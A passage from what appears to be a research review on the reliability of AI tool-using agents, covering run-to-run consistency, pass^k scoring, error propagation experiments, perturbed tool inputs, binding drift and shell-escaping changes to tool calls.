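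Yagubyan also scored each trace as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. Traces were correct 90.2% of the time where tool-order similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. The argument score had almost no correlation with correctness (0.12, not statistically significant), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The argument score treats every difference in text alike, so it can rate a harmful change as smaller than a harmless one. The refund run from the first section makes this easy to see. Here are two other runs of it, each compared with the original:

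| Second run | Tool order | Arguments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the name in lower case, gives the reason as "broken on arrival" and rewords the email | 1.00 | 0.59 | None |
| Sends the email to the Leeds customer's address | 1.00 | 0.87 | A stranger learns of the refund, and the customer hears nothing |

A score that mixes the two kinds of change could show no correlation with success even if every wrong address ruined a task. It also misses repeated errors, because ten runs that all use the same wrong address would get a perfect argument score.

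The correctness scoring checked important arguments against loose patterns, so a contact lookup passed if the name contained "alice", regardless of capitalization. The lookups themselves also tolerated such differences. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that much of the variation was harmless wording, but not that a wrong customer number or date would be harmless. Experiments described later test this directly by deliberately changing a single value. The scoring also partly determines the result for tools, because a run that skipped a required tool counted as incorrect by definition, and skipping a tool also lowers tool-order similarity.

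The sample is also small, with only 114 combinations of six models and 19 tasks, so an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool order.

The link between tool order and success also doesn't show that divergence caused the failures. A hard or vague request could make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. Lee avoids this problem by comparing runs by the same model on the same task, as described in the previous section. Yagubyan's comparison doesn't avoid it, because the high- and low-similarity groups contain different tasks and models.

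### Consistency and difficulty

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much question difficulty might explain the link. The main experiment used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the agent has to combine facts from two of ten passages. The agent could search for titles, open a passage or submit an answer. Four models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Yagubyan, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives the range of averages as 2.0 to 4.2.

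On questions where a model produced at most two sequences, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, accuracy was 41–65%. Mehta then looked only at questions that the four models together usually got right. The accuracy gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama, and it disappeared for Claude. Question difficulty therefore accounts for much of the gap, though apparently not all of it.

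Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. On 5.5–10% of questions, a model followed at most two paths and its most common answer was wrong. Taking the majority answer from three runs therefore added no more than two points to accuracy. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. This raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

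A smaller test, with 20 questions and five runs of each, varied the temperature. At temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence of actions in every run of a question. GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences per question, and Llama averaged 2.3.

Mehta reports that Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on about half the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. But Mehta also reports that pairs of Claude runs agreed only 74% of the time at step 2. These Claude figures seem inconsistent unless the two calculations define a difference differently.

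### Longer tasks and newer models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, five times on each task. There were 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. They compared runs by edit distance and by the share of steps that went to each type of action. Agents were more consistent in how often they used each type of action than in the order.

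Two runs can have the same mix of steps in a different order. An agent that searches, reads, searches and reads has the same mix as one that searches twice and then reads twice, but their order similarity is only 0.5. Two runs with the same order always have the same mix, so mix similarity is likely to be higher than order similarity, though this doesn't determine the size of the gap.

The finding is compatible with the stable tool order that Yagubyan reported. Yagubyan's tasks were short and often left little choice of order. For example, an agent can't email Alice before it has her address. Web research leaves far more freedom about what to look up first.

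*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, scores the mix of an agent's actions separately from their order. It mostly compares runs after rewording a request or altering the agent's environment, so its scores reflect those changes as well as ordinary run-to-run variation. In one test, the agent had to use an issue-tracking tool to get the description of a coding problem. For GPT-5-mini, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, similarity was 0.97 for the mix of actions and 0.58 for their order.

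Raj and colleagues also measured where in each run the differences occurred. In a data-processing test with reordered column headers, they occurred on average 22% of the way through for GPT-5-mini and 48% of the way through for Kimi-K2, which ran in a different harness, OpenHands. A monitor that watched only the opening steps would suit the GPT-5-mini agent better than the Kimi-K2 agent. The researchers also found runs that called the same tool and differed only in whether they filled in an optional argument. Their measures couldn't detect this difference, and they recommend developing measures that cover the contents of each call.

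### Success in all of k attempts

Many benchmarks record only whether each run succeeded. They can still measure repeatability by counting a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed, a measure usually written pass^k. The similarly named pass@k requires only one success. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test on planning and optimisation problems, reports both for three attempts.

If p is now the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all succeed is pᵏ, as with independent steps. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaged over a benchmark's tasks, these are called pass^k and pass@k, and both depend on how success is distributed across the tasks. Suppose one agent always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both score 60% on single attempts. With three attempts,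 the first agent still scores 60% on both measures, but the second scores 22% on pass^3 and 94% on pass@3.

Real agents fall between the two. Mehta cites a result from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that includes the airline tasks. GPT-4o scored 60% on single attempts, but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. If it had had the same 60% chance of success on every task, the second score would have been under 2%.

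An average success rate can completely hide differences between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the parts of user interfaces, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with about 24 going from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, three times per task. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4%, but Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all three attempts on 50.7% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across all the models, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

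For ten of the 12 models in that benchmark, more than half of the steps omitted from failed runs appeared in at least one of the same model's other two runs of the task. The models were evidently able to take those steps but did not do so every time.

The strongest recent models still get different results when they repeat a hard task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents software tasks in codebases they did not know, with five runs per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and in at least one run on 36. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned it in all five runs on 9 tasks and in at least one run on 47. Opus would be the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and Astra for someone who gets only one attempt.

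On easier tasks, the outcome may hardly vary. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never.

The traces behind those stable results still differed. On a task to clean up film titles in a spreadsheet, all five runs earned full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of mouse and keyboard actions. The longest run entered formulas for successive rows separately. The shortest selected the whole range, filled it with one formula and saved the file, in 40 seconds instead of 97. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the number of batches, while Rabanser and colleagues compared the types of action. Neither comparison shows whether newer models vary their arguments as much as the models in Yagubyan's study did.

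## Experiments that separate propagation from other causes of decline

Agents often make more mistakes late in a run than early on, and repeated runs don't show why. An earlier mistake may have caused the later ones. But the history is longer by then, and language models tend to use long inputs less reliably. The later steps may also be harder.

A test in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* shows that harder steps can look like a decline in the model. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters read 400 records one at a time and had to flag any code it had seen before. Its error rate was about six times as high after step 200 as before it. But a code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until the run is at least that long, so the hardest repeats all came late. When the gap was only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it had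 become no worse at catching these repeats. It did flag more new codes as repeats, 39 after step 200 compared with one before, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

### Clean-history runs and free runs

Researchers can isolate propagation by testing the same steps in a free run, where the model continues from its own earlier calls, and in a clean-history run. In the clean-history run, the test program records the model's choice but puts the correct call and output into the history before requesting the next step. If the refund agent picks the Leeds customer instead of the Bristol customer in step 2, the program counts an error and shows the agent a history in which it picked the Bristol customer, so a mistake in step 3 can't come from the one in step 2.

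The two tests use the same task, and their histories are about equally long at each step, so if accuracy is lower in the free run, the difference must come from what the history contains. If accuracy also declines within the clean-history run, that decline comes from the growing history or harder steps.

However, a clean history can change more than correctness. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, cite a concern that correct earlier steps act as worked examples and inflate later scores. Part of the gap would then come from the help of these examples. The style of the inserted answers can matter too. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests assistants on questions about video and sound, replaced models' earlier answers with correct ones. Scores did not always clearly improve, and the models quickly adopted the shorter format of the inserted answers.

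### How much accuracy small models lose

Noorain and colleagues ran both tests on the routing tasks described earlier, in which the correct next tool depends on whether the current number is odd or even. The chains had one, two, four, six or eight tool calls. The rule is the same at every step, so later steps are no harder. The researchers turned off random sampling and allowed the same number of retries in both tests.

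They write p for the share of steps a model gets right with a clean history and g for the share it gets right in a free run. The propagation loss is

L = 1 − g/p.

A loss of 0 means that free runs are as accurate as clean-history runs, and a loss of 1 means that the model gets nothing right in free runs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Calls in the chain | Tasks | Clean history (p) | Free run (g) | Loss (L) |
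|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 65 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

The 60 two-call tasks, for example, contain 120 steps. The model got about 83 right with a clean history and 71 in free runs. Until the model makes a mistake, it has the same history in both tests and gives the same answer, so the 12 additional errors in free runs must all be second steps that followed a wrong first step.

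Accuracy also fell in the clean-history runs, from 0.700 to 0.543. Mistakes in the history can't explain that decline, and Noorain and colleagues attribute it to the growing context. Accuracy fell much further in free runs, from 0.700 to 0.174. The loss stopped growing between six and eight calls, though only 23 tasks had eight calls. A second small model, ALLaM-2 7B, had almost the same loss at six calls, 0.684.

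### Models that rarely make a mistake

The loss measures little when a model makes almost no mistakes, because there are few errors to propagate. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 free-run steps. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% per step, and at that rate most 100-step runs would contain an error. With no errors and no chain longer than six calls, the test gives little evidence of how the model would cope with a mistake or how often it would make one in a long run.

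The position of an error also matters, because a mistake on the last step can't affect anything later. Suppose two models each make one mistake in every four-step run, the first model on step one and the second on step four, and that every step after a mistake counts as wrong. Both have a clean-history accuracy of 0.75. In free runs, the first model gets every step wrong and has a loss of 1, while the second still scores 0.75 and has a loss of 0.

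Llama 3.3 70B came close to this case. In the four-call tasks, six of its seven errors fell on the last step, so propagation seemed to have almost no effect on it. In the six-call tasks its loss was 0.190, although with only 12 tasks the plausible range is 0.062 to 0.345. Noorain and colleagues recommend reporting the share of errors on the last step alongside the loss.

### Two ways to score a step after a mistake

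The large losses depend heavily on how the researchers score the steps after a mistake. For the main figures, they compare each call with one fixed correct run. They could instead check whether each call is correct given the number the model actually has.

In an invented example, the model must call amber if its number is even and blue if it is odd. Amber returns the last two digits of 3x + 5, and blue returns the last two digits of 7x + 6. The formulas are hidden from the model, which starts with 12 and wrongly calls blue.

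| Step | Correct run | Model's run | Scored against the correct run | Scored by the number held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amber(12) → 41 | blue(12) → 90 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | blue(41) → 93 | amber(90) → 75 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | blue(93) → 57 | blue(75) → 31 | Wrong | Right |

The model broke the rule once. Comparing its steps with the correct run gives a score of zero out of three, while judging each step by the number the model held at the time gives two out of three. In step 3 it calls the same tool as the correct run, but with a different number. If it had called amber there, both methods would have marked the step wrong.

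The example also shows why scoring against the correct run hides recovery. To rejoin that run in step 2, the model would have to call blue with 41, a number it has never seen. It could redo the first step correctly by calling amber with 12, but this would return 41 one step too late, and the model would stay one step behind until the end. Neither method gives credit for this repair, although a careful agent should make it.

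In the experiment, none of the 869 steps after a mistake matched the correct run. Noorain and colleagues define the severity of a mistake as

severity = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake) / (accuracy before any mistake).

The scoring method left no correct steps after a mistake, which fixed severity at 1 whatever the language model did. The researchers had also fitted a version of the clean-contaminated-failed model, a statistical model that estimated severity at 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for the other. Both estimates were wrong, even though the fit passed its standard checks.

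The scoring also accounts for most of the 0.686 loss. If a model got each of six steps right with probability 0.572, and every step after its first mistake counted as wrong, its average accuracy in free runs would be 0.215, which gives a loss of 0.62. A model could therefore lose over 60% of its accuracy on this measure even if mistakes did not make it worse at following the rule.

Noorain and colleagues rescored the saved answers, judging each choice by the number the model held at that step, even if that number was wrong. Severity fell to 0.149 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.316 for ALLaM-2 7B. At a severity of 0.149, a model that gets 60 of 100 steps right before a mistake gets about 51 of 100 right after one. A mistake therefore seems to make the next choice worse, but most of the original loss came from correct choices applied to wrong numbers.

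These estimates are rough, with plausible ranges of 0.021 to 0.268 and 0.066 to 0.503. ALLaM-2 7B also tended to choose the opposite tool from the one the rule required, so its figure is weak evidence about a model that can do the task.

In the refund run with the wrong Dana Reyes, steps 2 to 5 are wrong when compared with the correct run, but only step 2 is wrong when each step is judged by the customer number the agent holds at that point. The first score matters more to the shop, because a stranger got the money, while the second is more useful to a developer looking for the fault. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compromises by marking every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. This gives the agent credit for recovering, but an annotator has to judge which steps depend on which.

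### Errors inserted into the history

In their 2025 running-sum test, Sinha and colleagues already scored each step against the total the model held, whether or not that total was correct. The prompt lists 100 words with a number for each, and each turn names the word to look up, so the task requires neither outside knowledge nor a plan of the model's own. Most of the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best model in the basic test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

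The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was their only task. When the researchers supplied the numbers and asked only for a running total, accuracy slowly declined. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing the other steps.

The comparison at turn 100 separates the effect of length from self-conditioning, which is the effect of errors in the history. If the history has no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Length affected larger models less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models self-conditioned when the history contained errors.

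The Qwen3 reasoning models avoided self-conditioning, but asking other models to think step by step did not prevent it. Gemma 3 models prompted this way still did worse after a history with errors, including when the researchers supplied written reasoning to match the wrong answers. Telling the Gemma 3 models to check the previous total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The same instruction hardly improved the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

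Removing older turns from the history did help. This suits a running sum, which needs only the latest total, but the refund agent would lose the customer's email address if its harness dropped step 1.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs, searching for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks). These figures are weaker evidence than the controlled test, because an agent can also repeat itself when it has no other approach to try.

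Models may repeat a specific mistake they have seen, as well as make more mistakes in general. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the context of seven open models. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched a wrong answer in the context. With four options and one wrong answer shown, about a third would match by chance.

### Follow-up experiments

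Research from 2026 has changed the test as well as the models, so it extends the running-sum result without repeating it exactly.

In the ledger test described at the start of this section, the Qwen3-8B model also had to number each record. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* then raised one number in the model's history to 10 above the true count, at or soon after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. It still added one each time, so scoring each count against the model's previous one would mark every later count as right. When each new message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

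A separate test inserted irrelevant text before every record. The model made counting errors in all 20 runs, although its input at step 100 was only about 14% longer. The irrelevant text caused the first counting error, and the model then carried the wrong count forward. An experimenter who saw only the wrong counts could not separate these two causes.

*When History Lies* (2026) makes the comparison in a setting closer to tool use. It pairs ordinary histories with misleading ones and with accurate summaries of the task's state, while keeping the correct next action the same. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 66.3% accuracy after ordinary training on correct actions, and 87.0% after training to imitate a model that could see the accurate summary. Some of the harm from a bad history may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

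In these tests, the model's mistakes can't change its environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested newer models on a benchmark where they can. The agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. Every edit left the wrong value in the grid. The score is the share of up to three outstanding squares that held the right value at the end.

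| History given to the model | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50% |
| Edited so that the agent appears to have saved the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Original plus an equally long note with no useful content | 51% |

Replacing errors with correct answers helps in a running-sum task, but in the grid task the model did worse with the edit than without it, plausibly because the edited history hid the sign that the grid still needed repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss fell on squares other than the one the edit concerned. The comparison with the note is also imperfect, because the note came from the user while the edit changed the agent's own call, and models may treat the two differently.

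In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They varied whether a change to the database had really happened and whether the history showed it as a success. The table gives the share of tasks the two models completed.

| | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |

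A report of success helped when it was true and hurt when it was false. False reports of failure also led models to repeat actions. In tasks where the change added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. The benefit of a success report clearly depended on the state of the database in seven of the eight models, and the result for the eighth, GPT-4o mini, was unclear.

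The two experiments show that recent models rely on the contents of their history, and that developers can't safely remove mistakes from it without also checking the state of the environment. They don't settle whether recent reasoning models condition on their own errors, because most of the models tested took over a run that another model had started.

### From synthetic tasks to ordinary work

Synthetic tasks make the causes easier to separate because they leave out much of what real agents do. In the tests by Noorain and colleagues, every call takes a single whole number and has one correct answer. All 389 errors that the models made with a clean history were wrong choices of tool, and none were miscopied numbers. The tests therefore can't show how often an agent gets a date or a customer's name wrong. Calling the wrong tool also never returns an error message that might alert the model.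 Noorain and colleagues planned further controls, including one in which the model had to transform a number before passing it on, but did not run them.

Sinha and colleagues note that real tasks can have several correct plans and steps of very different difficulty, so an agent that departs from the expected plan may still be right. Results from synthetic tasks are therefore good evidence that propagation exists and can be separated from the effect of length, but they don't show what share of failures in ordinary work is caused by propagation.

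More realistic tasks reintroduce the other causes of decline. Laskar and colleagues trained four small models on customer-support conversations. With clean histories, the average share of successful turns rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models had to continue from their own earlier turns, the best one completed only 8 of 77 workflows that needed tools, and an AI judge found that none of the 77 met the customer's goal without errors.

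Poor tool use explains much of what looks like severe propagation here. Even with a clean history, the best model produced exactly the right tool call only 18.1% of the time. Each workflow needed about two calls, and at that rate the model would get both right only about 3% of the time. The models completed more workflows than this, probably because the test allowed retries. The rise in the clean-history score came mainly from better text replies, which made up most of the turns.

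In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) show that a clean-history score can also be too pessimistic. They tested GPT-5.4 on retail and telecom support tasks with 128 tools. With a clean history, it chose the recorded next tool 57.2% of the time. In free runs, it completed 58.2% of the requests. Requests needed between two and three calls on average, so success would have been much lower if every departure from the recorded sequence had ruined the request. Some departures were probably valid alternatives, such as making two lookups in a different order, and the agent had up to 20 steps to complete each request.

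The slightly negative propagation loss that the formula would give for 58.2% and 57.2% would be meaningless, because one figure counts completed requests and the other counts matching tool choices. Free runs did depart from familiar sequences more often. When GPT-5.4 chose from a shortlist based on earlier successful runs, 11–13% of steps in clean-history tests followed a sequence of calls absent from those runs, compared with 33–40% in free runs. An unfamiliar sequence can still be correct, however.

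## Experiments that change one field, tool description or result

The routing tests in the previous section provide little information about wrong dates or customer numbers. In other experiments, researchers deliberately change a single item: a value in the user's request, a line in a tool's documentation, a field in the tool's output, or the record the agent treats as the current one.

### Five kinds of argument failure

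*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies five categories of mistakes that ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, made when it filled in arguments. Three annotators revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. The table gives a recorded example of each category.

| Failure | Request | What the agent passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Guess the gender of someone named Alex from the United States | The name, but no country | "Male", with 95% probability |
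| Redundant information | Suggest tech jobs for a project manager | A limit to US jobs, which the user had not asked for | A list of jobs |
| Hallucinated name | List the threads on page 5 of a forum board | An argument called page_size, which the tool does not have | Error |
| Task deviation | Find the first three papers on dark matter | The paper numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Error |
| Specification mismatch | Find searches related to "Bitcoin" worldwide | The region "world", which the tool does not support | Error |

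The tools still ran with missing or redundant information. The guess about Alex ignored the country, and the job search left out every job outside the United States, but both answers looked complete. Task deviation can be just as hard to spot. The invalid paper numbers caused an error, but in another example from the same paper, an agent asked about Australia sets the region to "US".

The error messages did not help the agents recover in the other runs. After the Bitcoin search failed, the agent tried the region "COUNTRY". The next error message contained a request for a different data_type, but the agent changed the region again, got a third error and gave up. The forum agent tried two other tools and also gave up.

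### Which alterations did most harm

For each of four models, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 traces with correct arguments. They then applied 15 alterations and checked whether the model still filled in the arguments correctly:

- In the tool documentation, they removed the descriptions of required arguments, removed the examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, swapped two descriptions, changed the order of the descriptions, or stated the wrong data type.
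- In the user's request, they removed the first value, removed the last value, replaced values with convoluted descriptions, or added distracting information.
- In the tool output, they replaced field names with labels such as "Object_1", put "ID_" in front of identifiers, rewrote field names in camel case or with underscores, or broke the JSON format.

The table gives the share of runs with a task deviation after seven of these alterations.

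| Alteration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from the request | 58% | 51% | 55% | 42% |
| Wrong data type in the documentation | 46% | 49% | 38% | 14% |
| Convoluted values in the request | 27% | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Descriptions from unrelated tools | 28% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Descriptions in a different order | 21% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
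| Output field names in camel case | 19% | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| Broken JSON in the output | 19% | 14% | 3% | 6% |

Removing a value from the request did the most harm. The models often made up a replacement, and only 4–11% of the wrong values closely resembled the original. Removal did no harm when the request still implied the value, for example when "Japanese language (ja)" lost only its code, or when the agent found another tool to look it up.

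A wrong data type was the most harmful change to the documentation for three of the four models. It led all four to break the tool's specification in 20.5–24% of runs, compared with at most 7.3% after any other change. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, which suggests that these errors come mainly from the models themselves.

The lower percentages are harder to interpret because the comparison does not include unaltered reruns. GPT-4o-mini deviated in about a fifth of runs even when the only change was to put field names in camel case, and it might have deviated nearly as often in an ordinary second run. The differences between rows are more informative. For GPT-4o-mini, a wrong data type caused about 29 percentage points more deviation than camel case did.

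More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of failure, and redundant information was especially likely to occur with task deviation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that one failure leads to another, but their analysis shows only which failures occurred together, not which came first. Task deviation was also so common that it would often accompany other failures by chance. A causal link is still plausible, since an unnecessary filter changes a tool's output and the agent then reasons from the wrong results.

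### Tests on newer models

The models in that study are old, so its rates are not estimates for current agents. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on tasks that need a single tool call. The models succeeded 97.9% of the time without alterations and 91.8% of the time with altered tool names or descriptions. Success fell to 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with simulated faults such as timeouts, and 45.5% with altered tool outputs.

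Altered outputs did little harm in the 2025 study, probably because most of the alterations changed labels and left the data intact. Zheng and colleagues also removed data or added competing values. When evidence was missing from the output, success fell to 14.2%. Some of these cases had no recoverable answer, but the scoring always required the original one. A human auditor could recover the answer at least partly from the altered output in 41 of 60 cases.

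In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models longer tasks from two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (finance, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across software applications). Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error in one of four places: the request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool definitions. Average scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, relative to the unaltered tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell by 5.7% on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon, and Claude Opus 5's fell by 15.8% and 11.6%.

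Five of the models had detailed results on both benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the request harmed them more than any other alteration, as in the 2025 study. In this test, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. On APEX-Agents, the harm was spread across many alterations, with errors in the written procedures doing slightly more damage than the rest.

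The type of change to a tool definition mattered more than its size. For one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, a false description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message to correct its misunderstanding.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. The model attempted each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 30 failures.

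### Switching to a wrong record and staying with one

In the refund run that went wrong, the agent picked the wrong Dana Reyes in step 2 and stayed with her. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, call this error propagation, using the term in a narrower sense, and measured it separately from binding drift. They call a particular customer, account or meeting an entity, and the agent's choice of an entity a binding. In binding drift, the agent starts with the right entity and later acts on another.

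In one of their tasks, the agent has to find the account of a company called Northwind Global, add a note to it, update its renewal date, and email "that account's owner". The database also contains Northwind Labs, which has a different owner. If the agent adds the note to the right account but then updates the renewal date of Northwind Labs, its binding has drifted. If it picks Northwind Labs at the start, it adds the note and the new date to the wrong account and emails that account's owner, so the last step looks consistent with the earlier ones.

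They wrote 200 such tasks about calendars, customer records, documents and support tickets, and tested eight models, from Amazon's small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5. When the models chose the entity themselves, 18% of the runs that started with the right one later drifted from it. Among 128 runs with at least three scored actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third.

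An obvious remedy is an entity lock, in which the harness stores the first entity the agent chooses and makes later steps reuse it. The lock eliminated drift. To test it after a wrong start, Suresh Babu and Indukuri added a history entry that named the wrong entity as the one the agent had already identified, and set the lock to that entity. Each row of the table covers 1,280 runs.

| Protection | Actions on the wrong entity | Unnecessary questions to the user | Runs with every action right |
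|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Check by a second model call (Nova Micro) | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Check against the known answer | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

Without a lock, the models often went back to the right entity. The lock prevented this because it keeps the first choice even when it is wrong. In the clean-contaminated-failed model, a lock makes new errors less likely but also removes the chance of recovery. For Claude Opus 4.5, which usually recovered without the lock, adding it increased wrong actions from 52 to 442. Across the eight models, wrong actions rose from 61 to 1,011 in tasks like the Northwind one, where a later entity depends on the first.

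The experimenters had locked in the wrong entity themselves, so the lock was bound to add wrong actions. The size of the effect is more useful because it helps show when a lock is worthwhile. After a wrong start, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions per run. If drift causes one wrong action in each run where it occurs, a lock reduces the total number of wrong actions only when the agent's first choice is right in at least 89% of runs. This threshold is rough because it combines results from different sets of runs.

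The second model call avoids the problem by working from the user's original description and the list of candidates, without the agent's earlier steps. Its answer replaces the agent's choice if the two differ. This removed 79% of the wrong actions, but the agents asked almost three times as many questions and got slightly fewer runs entirely right. Some of the questions scored as unnecessary may have been reasonable, because the history contradicted the request.

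### Changes between the model and the program

A correct value can still change after the model has written it into a call. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, followed commands that agents send to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands on a computer. A command passes through five stages, which they call hops:

1. In tool serialization, the harness turns the model's structured call into text.
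2. In the host wrapper, the harness places this text inside a longer command and starts the shell.
3. In the shell parse, the shell interprets quotation marks and special characters.
4. At the process interface, the operating system hands the arguments to the program.
5. In the target parser, the program interprets the arguments it received.

A quotation mark or backslash meant for the last program that handles a command can be removed by an earlier one. Suppose an agent on Windows writes a Python script that saves the folder name "C:\\new" in a settings file. Python reads two backslashes as one, so the file should contain C:\new. But the way Claude Code starts its shell on Windows can merge the two backslashes before they reach Python. If it does, Python reads "\n" as a line break, saves "C:" on one line and "ew" on the next, and finishes without an error.

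To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues passed 47,828 shell calls through the same hops to a substitute program that reported what it received without running it. Six developers' agents had made the calls on Windows over 11 weeks. The hops changed 1,199 calls (2.5%), all of them among the 11,982 that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Of those 11,982 calls, 10% changed. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12% of such calls changed, and 67% of those with a pair of backslashes did.

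Yang and colleagues call a change loud if the result the agent receives contains an error, and silent if it doesn't. When Claude Code's wrapper merged backslashes, 80.7% of the changes were silent.

These rates depend heavily on the platform and on what the developers were doing. For two developers outside the company, also on Windows, only 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 vulnerable calls changed. On Linux, none of 161,214 calls from outside developers changed, because the harness passed each command to the shell as a single argument. Commands did change on Linux when a harness typed them into an interactive shell or rewrote them first.

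Loud changes can mislead an agent about its own work. In the company's sessions, 426 calls failed with an error about the syntax of the command or script. In 306 of them, the agent had written a valid command and a hop had damaged it, but the error message referred to the agent's text. Agents recovered from 162 of these 306 failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries, and did not retry the other 114.

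Yang and colleagues also gave four models 135 chains of three to seven dependent tool calls. One way of starting PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, splits values that contain spaces. It changed at least one call in 524 of the 540 runs, including the first call in 483 of them. The program usually rejected the damaged call. Some models then rewrote the call without the part of the value that had been split off, which can make the error go unnoticed because the shortened value may be valid.

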